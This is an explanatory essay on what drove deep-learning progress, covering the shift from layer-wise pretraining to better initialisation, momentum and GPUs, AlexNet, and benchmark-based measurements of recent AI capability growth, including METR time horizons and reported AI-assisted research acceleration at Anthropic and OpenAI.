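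He ran it on the three image autoencoders from the 2006 paper. On the synthetic curves, the new method reached a test error of 0.20 from random weights, compared with 0.82 for pretraining followed by the older search method. Adding pretraining to the new method made no real difference (0.21). On digits, pretraining still helped. Training error was almost the same from random weights (1.64) as from pretrained ones (1.63), but test error fell from 2.78 to 2.46 with pretraining. Erhan and colleagues' explanation predicts this combination of equal training error and lower test error. Pretraining had therefore helped networks both fit the training data and generalize to new data, and a better search method could replace it only for the first.

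Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, showed that even the second-order method was mostly unnecessary. They used momentum, which Boris Polyak had published in 1964. The program keeps a velocity v for each weight w and updates both at every step:

v ← μv − ε × gradient

w ← w + v

Along the valley floor the gradient keeps the same sign, so the velocity builds up to 1/(1 − μ) times an ordinary step, or 100 times for μ = 0.99. The gradient across the valley keeps changing sign, so its contributions largely cancel. Yurii Nesterov published a variant in 1983 that computes the gradient after the weights have moved with the old velocity, so it corrects overshooting sooner.

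On the curves task, plain gradient descent reached a training error of 0.48, and adding Nesterov's version of momentum lowered it to 0.074. Martens had reported 0.11, though he used a penalty on large weights, and an improved form of his method reached 0.058. The size of the starting weights mattered even more than momentum. Halving them raised the error from 0.074 to 16, while doubling them raised it only to 0.083. Sutskever and colleagues reported only training errors on these tasks, so their results don't show how well the networks would handle new images. They concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random weights had probably failed because of how researchers chose those weights. Their example was the 2006 autoencoder paper, which shared an author, Hinton, with their own.

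These were old ideas that researchers had overlooked or dismissed. Some experts had advised against momentum because in theory it gives no benefit in the final stage of training, but deep networks make most of their progress earlier. Using these ideas at this scale also required modern computers. The curves network has about 840,000 weights and processed 150 million images during training, which takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A computer doing a million operations a second, fast for a desktop machine in 1986, would have needed 24 years.

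### Clustering in place of RBMs

In 2011 Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and Honglak Lee questioned the use of RBMs rather than the need for pretraining. They learned features without labels from small patches of the CIFAR-10 photographs, applied them across each image, and trained a simple classifier on the results. One of their methods for learning features was k-means clustering, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s. It picks typical patches and describes any new patch by how close it is to each one.

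With 1,600 features, k-means classified 77.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 72.4% for RBMs and 73.4% for autoencoders. With 4,000 features, it reached 79.6%. An older and simpler method had replaced the RBM, helped by extra compute for more features. Glorot and colleagues' deep networks, which ignored the layout of the pixels, classified only about half of the same kind of images correctly. Applying small features across the whole image probably made much more difference than the choice between RBMs and k-means. K-means also learned from unlabelled data, so the result doesn't count against that approach.

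### Hinton's list, and what pretraining still did

By 2015, Hinton's lecture slides listed four reasons for the early failure of backpropagation: too little labelled data, slow computers, badly chosen starting weights and the wrong non-linearity. The lack of pretraining was not among them. Experiments in 2010 and 2011 had addressed all four. Cireşan and colleagues multiplied the data and the computing speed, while the Montreal group corrected the starting weights and the non-linearity. In 2006, Hinton and Salakhutdinov had also named computers, data and starting weights, but they thought then that finding good starting weights required a stack of RBMs. In many cases, drawing the weights at random from a suitable range turned out to be enough.

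Pretraining still helped when labelled data was scarce. When Glorot and colleagues gave ReLU networks labels for only a small part of the toy photographs, pretraining on all the images helped a great deal, and the advantage shrank as they added labels. They also predicted star ratings from restaurant reviews, using 10,000 labelled reviews and 300,000 unlabelled ones. A network with three hidden layers had a typical error of 0.746 stars with pretraining and at best 0.833 without it. Most fields had little labelled data in 2006, so pretraining had a practical value then that tests on large labelled datasets don't show.

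Pretraining also persuaded people to work on deep networks again, and Sutskever and colleagues credit the 2006 work with this. Some of the methods that replaced pretraining came directly out of research on it. Glorot and Bengio studied starting weights because pretraining, which is one way of choosing them, had made such a difference. Vinod Nair and Hinton had tried rectified units in RBMs before Glorot and colleagues used them without pretraining.

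However, the same research may have discouraged simpler experiments. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that nobody had published results for very large plain networks on MNIST partly because the Montreal group had found that deep networks without pretraining did no better than shallow ones. Schmidhuber had worked on deep learning since 1991 and needed no persuading, so his group might well have trained its networks in 2010 even without this research. If so, pretraining brought the revival forward by a few years at most, but there is no way to check this.

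### How language models are pretrained

The first and longest stage in building a language model is still called "pretraining", but the procedure is different. Training starts from random weights. The network takes a passage as input and assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and backpropagation adjusts all the layers together to make the actual next fragment more probable. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that fragment's probability, so raising the probability from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the error from 1.39 to 0.69.

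In the layer-wise method, each layer had its own training objective, and derivatives didn't pass through the whole network until fine-tuning. A language model has one objective for the entire network, and derivatives pass through dozens of layers from the first step. This works only because of remedies like those of 2010 to 2013 and later ones such as shortcut connections, which carry signals around a layer.

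A pretrained stack of RBMs mostly served as a starting point for a classifier, which then learned its task from labels. A pretrained language model, by contrast, can already continue a text, translate or answer questions to some extent, and later training makes it more useful and reliable.

Layer-wise pretraining and language-model pretraining both address the shortage of labels by learning from unlabelled data first, and that part of the 2006 approach has lasted. But language models learn by predicting the next fragment of a text. That procedure is closer to Schmidhuber's recurrent networks of 1991, which learned by predicting the next item in a sequence, than to anything built from RBMs.

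## What did faster computers and larger datasets contribute up to 2012?

Better starting weights and better units made deep networks trainable, but large ones still took weeks to train, so researchers kept them small. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, listed four recent deep belief networks, the largest with 3.8 million weights. They wanted to train one with 100 million. Waiting for a faster processor no longer helped much, because the speed of a single core was reaching a limit set by its power consumption.

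### Deep belief networks on a graphics card

Raina and colleagues ran the same learning rule, one-step contrastive divergence, on a graphics card with 240 small cores and on a good dual-core processor. The table gives the time each took to process a million training examples with a single RBM.

| Visible × hidden units | Weights | Processor | Graphics card | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 |
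| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 |

The graphics card gave the largest speedups on large networks, which had enough computation to use all its cores. It cut the training time for a four-layer deep belief network with about 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day.

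However, moving numbers between the card and the computer's main memory was slow. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, of which the card spent only 0.5% on arithmetic and the rest on these transfers. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights on the card and sent it training examples in large batches. For sparse coding, another way of learning features without labels, they had to devise a new algorithm that the card could run in parallel.

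A sceptic can fairly credit most of this gain to hardware, since the engineering involved no new idea about learning. But Raina and colleagues measured only running time. They expected larger networks to perform better, and other experiments were needed to test this.

### Sixteen thousand processor cores

Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford suspected that unsupervised networks had learned only simple features, such as edges, because researchers shrank their images and models to finish training in a reasonable time. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), they trained a network with a billion weights, about 100 times as many as other large networks of the period. It learned from 10 million frames of YouTube videos, each 200 pixels square, and training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total.

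The network was an autoencoder with three stages, trained on unlabelled images. Each stage detected features in small patches of the image, pooled the outputs of neighbouring detectors, and evened out the contrast. After training, Le and colleagues searched for single units that responded to faces, using 37,000 test images, about 35% of which showed a face. The best unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy. Other units responded to cats and to human bodies.

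They also ran a set of controls, which help to separate the effects of method, data and computing power.

| Network or method | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Full network | 81.7% |
| Without the contrast step | 78.5% |
| Full network, no faces in the training images | 72.5% |
| K-means clustering | 72.5% |
| Older type of autoencoder, three layers | 72.3% |
| Older type of autoencoder, six layers | 70.9% |
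| Full network with random weights, untrained | 67.0% |
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |

The older autoencoders and k-means also ran on 1,000 machines for three days, but they beat always answering "no face" by less than half as much. Computing power on this scale was therefore not enough without a suitable method. The comparison is less fair to k-means, which worked on images shrunk to 40 pixels square to save computation. Removing the faces from the training images reduced accuracy by a similar amount, so the content of the data mattered about as much as the method. All the accuracies are somewhat inflated, because Le and colleagues used the test images to pick the best unit and its cut-off.

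They then trained the network to name objects in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On an edition with 22,000 categories, the best earlier system they knew of was right 9.3% of the time. Their network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights and 15.8% when it started from the features it had learned without labels, so about two-thirds of the improvement needed no pretraining. But on a smaller edition with 10,000 categories, the network scored 16.1% without pretraining, just below the earlier record of 16.7%, and 19.2% with it. Pretraining still helped even with millions of labelled photographs.

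Few laboratories had 1,000 machines to spare. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained a similar network, with 1.8 billion weights, in a couple of days on three servers with four graphics cards each. The unit that best detected faces was 88.2% accurate on a comparable test.

Coates and colleagues then used 16 servers to train a network with 11.2 billion weights on the same 10 million images, which took about three days. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.5% on faces, from 80.2% to 74.5% on upper bodies and from 73.0% to 69.4% on cats. Careful tuning improved the figures only slightly, and Coates and colleagues thought that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

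Six times as many weights with nearly the same method brought no benefit, which counts against crediting hardware alone. The larger network may have needed more data rather than a better method, since the number of images stayed the same. Others continued to build larger networks. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) describes an unsupervised network with 15 billion weights but only three layers, and lists vanishing gradients among the difficulties of adding more layers.

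### AlexNet

AlexNet, the network that changed the field, was much smaller and learned from labels. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built it at Toronto for the 2012 ImageNet contest. ImageNet held over 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories, labelled by people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Earlier labelled collections typically held tens of thousands of photographs. The contest used 1,000 of the categories, with 1.2 million training images.

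Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a network with 650,000 units and 60 million weights. It processes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels as follows:

1. The first layer applies 96 feature detectors, each covering 11 × 11 pixels, at positions four pixels apart.
2. The second layer applies 256 detectors to the results, each covering a 5 × 5 area.
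3. Three more convolutional layers follow, with 384, 384 and 256 detectors covering 3 × 3 areas.
4. After the first, second and fifth layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest output in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood.
5. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units combine the features, and a last layer gives each of the 1,000 categories a probability.

Convolution greatly reduces the number of weights. A detector in the first layer has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, one for each pixel and colour, so all 96 detectors have about 35,000. The network applies each detector, with the same weights, at about 3,000 positions. If it used separate weights at every position, as Google's network did, this layer alone would have over 100 million.

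Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics cards that sold for $500 each at launch, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, estimates that the training used about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and would have taken well over a month on an ordinary processor of the time.

In the contest, the winning entry's five guesses left out the correct label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Hinton's slides give slightly different figures. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 contest's images, where the error was 17.0% with five guesses and 37.5% with one.

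### What was old, what was new and what money bought

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several parts of the network by removing or replacing them. The table shows how much each part reduced the five-guess error, where they measured it.

| Ingredient | Where it came from | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution and backpropagation | In use by 1989 | Removing any convolutional layer made the results worse |
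| Shifted and mirrored copies of images | Common practice | Substantial overfitting without them |
| ReLUs | Revived around 2010 | A small test network learned several times faster than with tanh |
| Dropout | 2012 | Substantial overfitting without it |
| Scaling each output by its neighbours' | Similar to a method of 2009 | 1.2 points |
| Overlapping pooling areas | Unusual in 2012 | 0.3 points |
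| Second graphics card | Bought | 1.2 points |
| ImageNet | Built with paid labelling | Not measured |

Dropout switches off each hidden unit with a probability of one half each time the network trains on an image. Because a unit then can't depend on particular other units being present, it has to learn something that is useful on its own. This reduces overfitting but roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

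The second card allowed twice as many detectors in each convolutional layer, which reduced the error by no more than the scaling formula did. The three measured effects add up to 2.7 points, but AlexNet led the runner-up by 10.9. Most of the lead must have come from the basic design, a deep convolutional network that learned all its features from the photographs, and from whatever made a network of that size trainable.

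Neither the data nor the hardware explains why AlexNet beat its rivals in 2012, because the runner-up had the same 1.2 million photographs and any research group could have bought two $500 graphics cards. Unlike the Toronto group, most computer vision researchers still believed that people had to design the features by hand.

Data and hardware are much better explanations for why nobody built AlexNet in 1989. Even with 1.2 million photographs, the network overfitted badly unless Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies. They wrote that without these copies they would have had to use a much smaller network. With only tens of thousands of photographs, 60 million weights would almost certainly have been far too many. The evidence for ImageNet's importance is indirect, though, because these experiments varied the network and not the number of photographs.

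Hinton has also changed his account of why the networks of the 1980s failed. In *Deep Learning Comes of Age*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2013, he gave the same three reasons he had implied in 2006, including poor starting weights. When the AlexNet paper was reprinted in 2017, he and his co-authors added a prologue in which they blamed only the shortages of labelled data and computation. Yet the paper itself ranks the ReLU first among the network's unusual features, ahead of the second graphics card, and credits it with making experiments on such large networks possible. Without the ReLU, training would have taken several times longer and each attempt would have lasted weeks instead of days, so this change of method saved time as a faster computer would have.

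### LeCun's 1989 digit reader, rerun

Computers in 1989 were far too slow to train AlexNet. LeCun's network of that year, which read handwritten digits from postal codes, had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. Each image needed about 64,000 multiply-add operations in the forward pass and roughly twice as many in the backward pass, so the 23 passes through the data used about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. AlexNet used ten million times as much, which would have taken about 80,000 years at the speed of LeCun's run.

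Today's methods would have failed to recognise photographs on the computers of the 1980s. Even with the 44-fold saving in computation that Hernandez and Brown found by 2019, training would have taken nearly 2,000 years on the 1989 workstation.

For digit recognition, however, Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network in 2022 and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster than the original. He then added modern techniques one by one, keeping the network about the same size. This resembles the thought experiment of giving old computers to someone who knows the new methods. Later he tested the effect of more data.

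| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's published result | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's reconstruction | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Plus a modern error function | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| Plus a modern optimiser | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| Plus shifting images by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| Plus dropout and ReLUs | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| Reconstruction with more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All modern techniques with more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

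The error function compares the probability given to each digit with the right answer, and the optimiser adapts the step size separately for each weight. Together, the modern techniques cut the mistakes on 2,007 test images by about 60%, from 82 to 32. Training also took nearly four times as long, which would have meant almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation, a feasible wait for a patient researcher.

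With the old methods, seven times as much data removed only about a third of the mistakes. Karpathy made 100 passes through the larger dataset, so the network processed about 30 times as many images as in the original run. This would have taken about three months in 1989. In this case, better methods reduced the error more than extra data did and required far less computation.

The largest single improvement came from shifting the images, which is an easy way to imitate a larger dataset. It needs no theory developed after 1989. But how much each step appears to contribute depends on the order in which Karpathy added them, and he also lengthened the training along the way.

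The reconstruction wasn't exact. The original images appear to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the same size, and he had to guess how LeCun had set the starting weights and connected two of the layers. He also checked every change against the same test images, which tends to understate the final error. The rise from 4.09% to 4.38% amounts to five images and could easily be chance.

Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turned the exercise into teaching notebooks in which students rebuild the 1989 network and then try to improve it with modern techniques. It uses the same network, so it can't show whether the result holds for other tasks.

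The choice of task matters a great deal, because a network this small benefits little from modern hardware or many modern methods. Karpathy found that training took longer on a powerful data-centre graphics processor than on the laptop, because processing one small image at a time left most of the chip idle. Replacing tanh with ReLUs made little difference by itself, probably because vanishing gradients are hardly a problem in a network with so few layers. Shortcut connections and several other later inventions mainly help much larger networks, and a miniature transformer of about the same size did worse than LeCun's design. Karpathy soon ran out of easy improvements and concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

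## How fast have results improved, and has the pace changed?

Test scores show how fast machine learning has improved at its tasks, whether the improvement came from methods, computers or data. But they are hard to follow over long periods because few tests have stayed useful for more than a few years.

### Digits, photographs and speech

Handwritten digit recognition has one of the longest records of results. In a 2017 blog post, Constantin collected the best results on MNIST, which has a test set of 10,000 digit images. In 1998 the leading programs misread 0.7% to 0.8% of them, or about 75 images. The lowest error fell to 0.4% (about 40 images) within five years, but only to 0.39% (about 39) within ten. It then fell to 0.23% (about 23) and, by the time of the post, to 0.21% (about 21). The last improvement, of about two images, could easily be chance.

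Constantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing, then withdrew the claim because an error rate near zero cannot fall much further. The table therefore shows how much each ImageNet contest winner reduced the error rate, as a share of the previous winner's rate. It leaves out entries that used extra training data.

| Year | Error with five guesses | Share of last year's errors removed |
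|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 46% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% |

AlexNet won in 2012, and each of the next three winners improved on the previous year's winner about as much as AlexNet had improved on the 2011 winner. So 2012 looks more like the start of a faster period than a single jump, although there is only one yearly gain from before 2012 for comparison.

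Progress in speech recognition sped up in 2011, when researchers at Microsoft used a deep network to model the sounds and cut errors on recorded telephone calls by about a third. According to Constantin, error rates had fallen quickly before deep learning but had levelled off well above 10% for ordinary conversation. By 2016 Microsoft's best system got 6.3% of the words wrong on a standard set of calls, and a year later it got 5.1% wrong.

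Other fields had no such break. Neural networks were first used for question answering in 2014 and did not beat the existing trend, and an older technique still gave the best results in recognising paraphrases. Computer chess ratings had risen roughly linearly for years without deep learning. A 400-point lead on that scale means an expected score ten times the opponent's, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the ratio of expected scores against a fixed opponent. Constantin found that exponential growth in hardware raised AlphaGo's rating linearly at best, and that faster improvement would require new algorithms.

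Progress would therefore have seemed gradual in 2010. By 2015 it would have seemed fast for images and speech, but ordinary for language. These tests can no longer measure progress because current systems already score near the maximum on them.

### How a test wears out

A common formula gives the probability that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the RBM, and *a* sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1, an old test has difficulty 0, and a new one has difficulty 4.

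| Model | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| B | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| C | 5 | 99% | 73% |

Suppose model C is as far ahead of model B as B is of model A. On an old test, B scores 22 points more than A, but C scores only 4 more than B because the test has become saturated, so progress seems to have stopped. On a new test, C scores 46 points more than B, so progress seems to have sped up. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that researchers keep replacing saturated tests with harder ones, whose scores aren't comparable with the earlier results.

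Flawed questions lower the highest score a model can get. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores only 90%. A model that improves from 85% to 89% then seems to have removed about a quarter of its errors, but it has removed four-fifths of the errors it could. Lucky guesses similarly raise the score of a model that knows none of the answers.

Training a model on test questions usually inflates its score. If a model has memorised a fifth of the questions and can solve half of the others, it scores 60% instead of 50%. Questions spread across the web as a test ages, so newer models are more likely to have been trained on them, and scores can rise from year to year even if ability doesn't.

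### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the problem of saturation by applying the same kind of formula to many tests at once. Epoch AI chooses an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test so that the predicted scores best match the actual ones. In the example, model B's scores are informative on both tests, so the index can use them to compare A with C even if A and C never took the same test.

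The formula doesn't set the unit of the scale, so Epoch AI sets it with two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. That is a gain of 20 points in fourteen months, or about 17 a year. Over the longer period since late 2024, Epoch AI estimates that the best scores have grown by 14 points a year, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that rate, the best model of October 2026 would score about 166.

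Combining tests doesn't remove the effect of leaked or flawed questions. Any claim that the index has sped up depends on the assumption that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom.

### METR's time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty in a more concrete unit, the time a skilled person needs to do it. This puts very easy and very hard tasks on one scale. Its original study combined three sets of tasks, mostly from software work. The easiest take a person a few seconds, and the hardest are research problems that can take an expert a working day.

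For each model, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but a horizon of only 27 minutes for 80% success. These values make β about 0.41, so the model would succeed on about 43% of eight-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks.

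| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 s | under 1 s |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 s | 2 s |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 s | 10 s |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | 37 s |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 min | 29 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | about 16 h | about 3 h |

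From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, then barely changed for a year. It doubled about every three months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Mythos Preview, but the doubling time is nearly five months if measured from GPT-4. These rates are approximate because the table mixes two versions of METR's task collection.

The recent values are also the least certain. METR later lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox explains that tasks become more expensive to create and check as they get longer, so METR has few that the best models can't do. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeats METR's warning that measurements around 16 hours are noisy. The time horizon therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed after the spring of 2026.

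### Testing for acceleration

A few strong models can make recent results fit a steeper line by chance, so Epoch AI used a stricter test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity, using only the results before a certain date, and checked how well each one predicted the next six months. It then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

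Epoch AI applied this to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the first three. Two straight lines predicted these best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and first appeared in 2024. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves predicted the results nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on an exact rate.

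WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The results also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The other three indices lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

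Reasoning models don't isolate the effect of better methods either, because developers made two changes at about the same time. They began to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and to use more computation on each answer.

OpenAI's records suggest that the change came from these later stages and not from pretraining. In November 2026 it published each model's average error at predicting the next word fragment after pretraining alone. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure, while test results improved enormously. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the flat stretch is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount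 of test text.

How large the improvement looks in the same figures depends on the choice of scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at an error of about 0.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol had an error of around 0.82. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next fragment rose only from 44% to 47%. In April, The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* had quoted Pachocki complaining about the recent pace.

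### METR's study of Anthropic

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders notice a change of pace late. METR got an earlier look at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what they could see, which includes test scores of unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of Anthropic's methods over time and spending on AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools). They also held about 15 interviews.

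METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks in general about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's factor is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported earlier because METR added unreleased models. Zvi grants that the released models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version of the ECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more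 influence on Epoch AI's.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It roughly estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra 0.9, then without AI assistance Anthropic would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

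In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported a far larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. In a note that July, METR (2026) had pointed out that research depends on compute as well as labour, and guessed that researchers would need to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double.

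Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to The Indian Express. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

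METR also gave reasons why its figure might be too high. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

### A change of pace is not the pace

METR ruled out training compute as the reason the pace changed, but growth in compute can still account for much of the progress. Suppose a company's score rises by 10 points a year, 6 from growing training compute and 4 from better methods. If compute keeps growing at the same rate and AI assistance raises the contribution of methods to 13 points, the score rises by 19 points a year. The increase comes entirely from methods, but compute still contributes 6 of the 19 points, so progress would slow by almost a third if training compute stopped growing.

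Compute also affects how fast methods improve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon as a function of effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the gain from better methods. Methods improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants (this β has nothing to do with METR's curve). Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. As methods get better, further improvement becomes harder, so E has to keep growing to maintain the pace. If β and λ are equal, methods that are ten times better need ten times as much experimental compute to keep improving at the same rate.

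The model leaves out researchers' labour, so it probably gives too much weight to compute. AI assistance could raise the rate by helping people choose and run better experiments. But the assistants also use compute, which METR's statement about training compute doesn't cover.

### OpenAI's figures and Naam's objection

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September.

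Part of the rise may come from the choice of tasks, as OpenAI warned. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. With equal numbers of each, the average success rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring, the average would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

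More activity doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, as TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also notes. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that this coincided with both wider use of agents and more available compute, so the record can't be credited to either alone.

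In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the usual indices greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Converting ECI scores into METR horizons, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points, gives tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

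Some of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on generally skilled programmers, while a specialist might need only a tenth of the time. That could shrink the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold, and Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work. His objection is strong against reading a 16-hour horizon as two days of dependable work, but it is weaker as evidence of slow progress, because success on OpenAI's longer tasks at least doubled in seven months. Naam replies that the length of tasks agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. In an article that September, he still expected AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology.

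OpenAI's overall scores show little sign of a doubling like Anthropic's. iXBT reports that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% above Epoch AI's longer-run rate of 14. Even that difference is doubtful, because OpenAI's models score higher on the internal version than on the original. However, the average could hide a speed-up in the last few months.

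Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's on training compute if the extra money went into experiments, staff and running the agents.

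## How much of the gain do statistical studies credit to algorithms?

A score can rise because of better methods, more compute or both. To divide the credit, researchers need to know how fast training compute grew and how fast the compute needed for a given result fell. They know the growth in training compute fairly well, but their estimates of how fast the compute needed fell differ so much that either side of the dispute could find support in them.

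### Training compute before and after 2010

Before deep learning took off in the early 2010s, the compute in the largest training runs grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law, according to Hernandez and Brown. At that pace, compute doubles about every two years and grows 32-fold in a decade. Since then, training compute has doubled about every six months, according to a 2022 estimate by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, cited in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That rate gives million-fold growth in a decade. The compute in the very largest runs grew even faster between 2012 and 2018, doubling every four months and increasing 300,000-fold.

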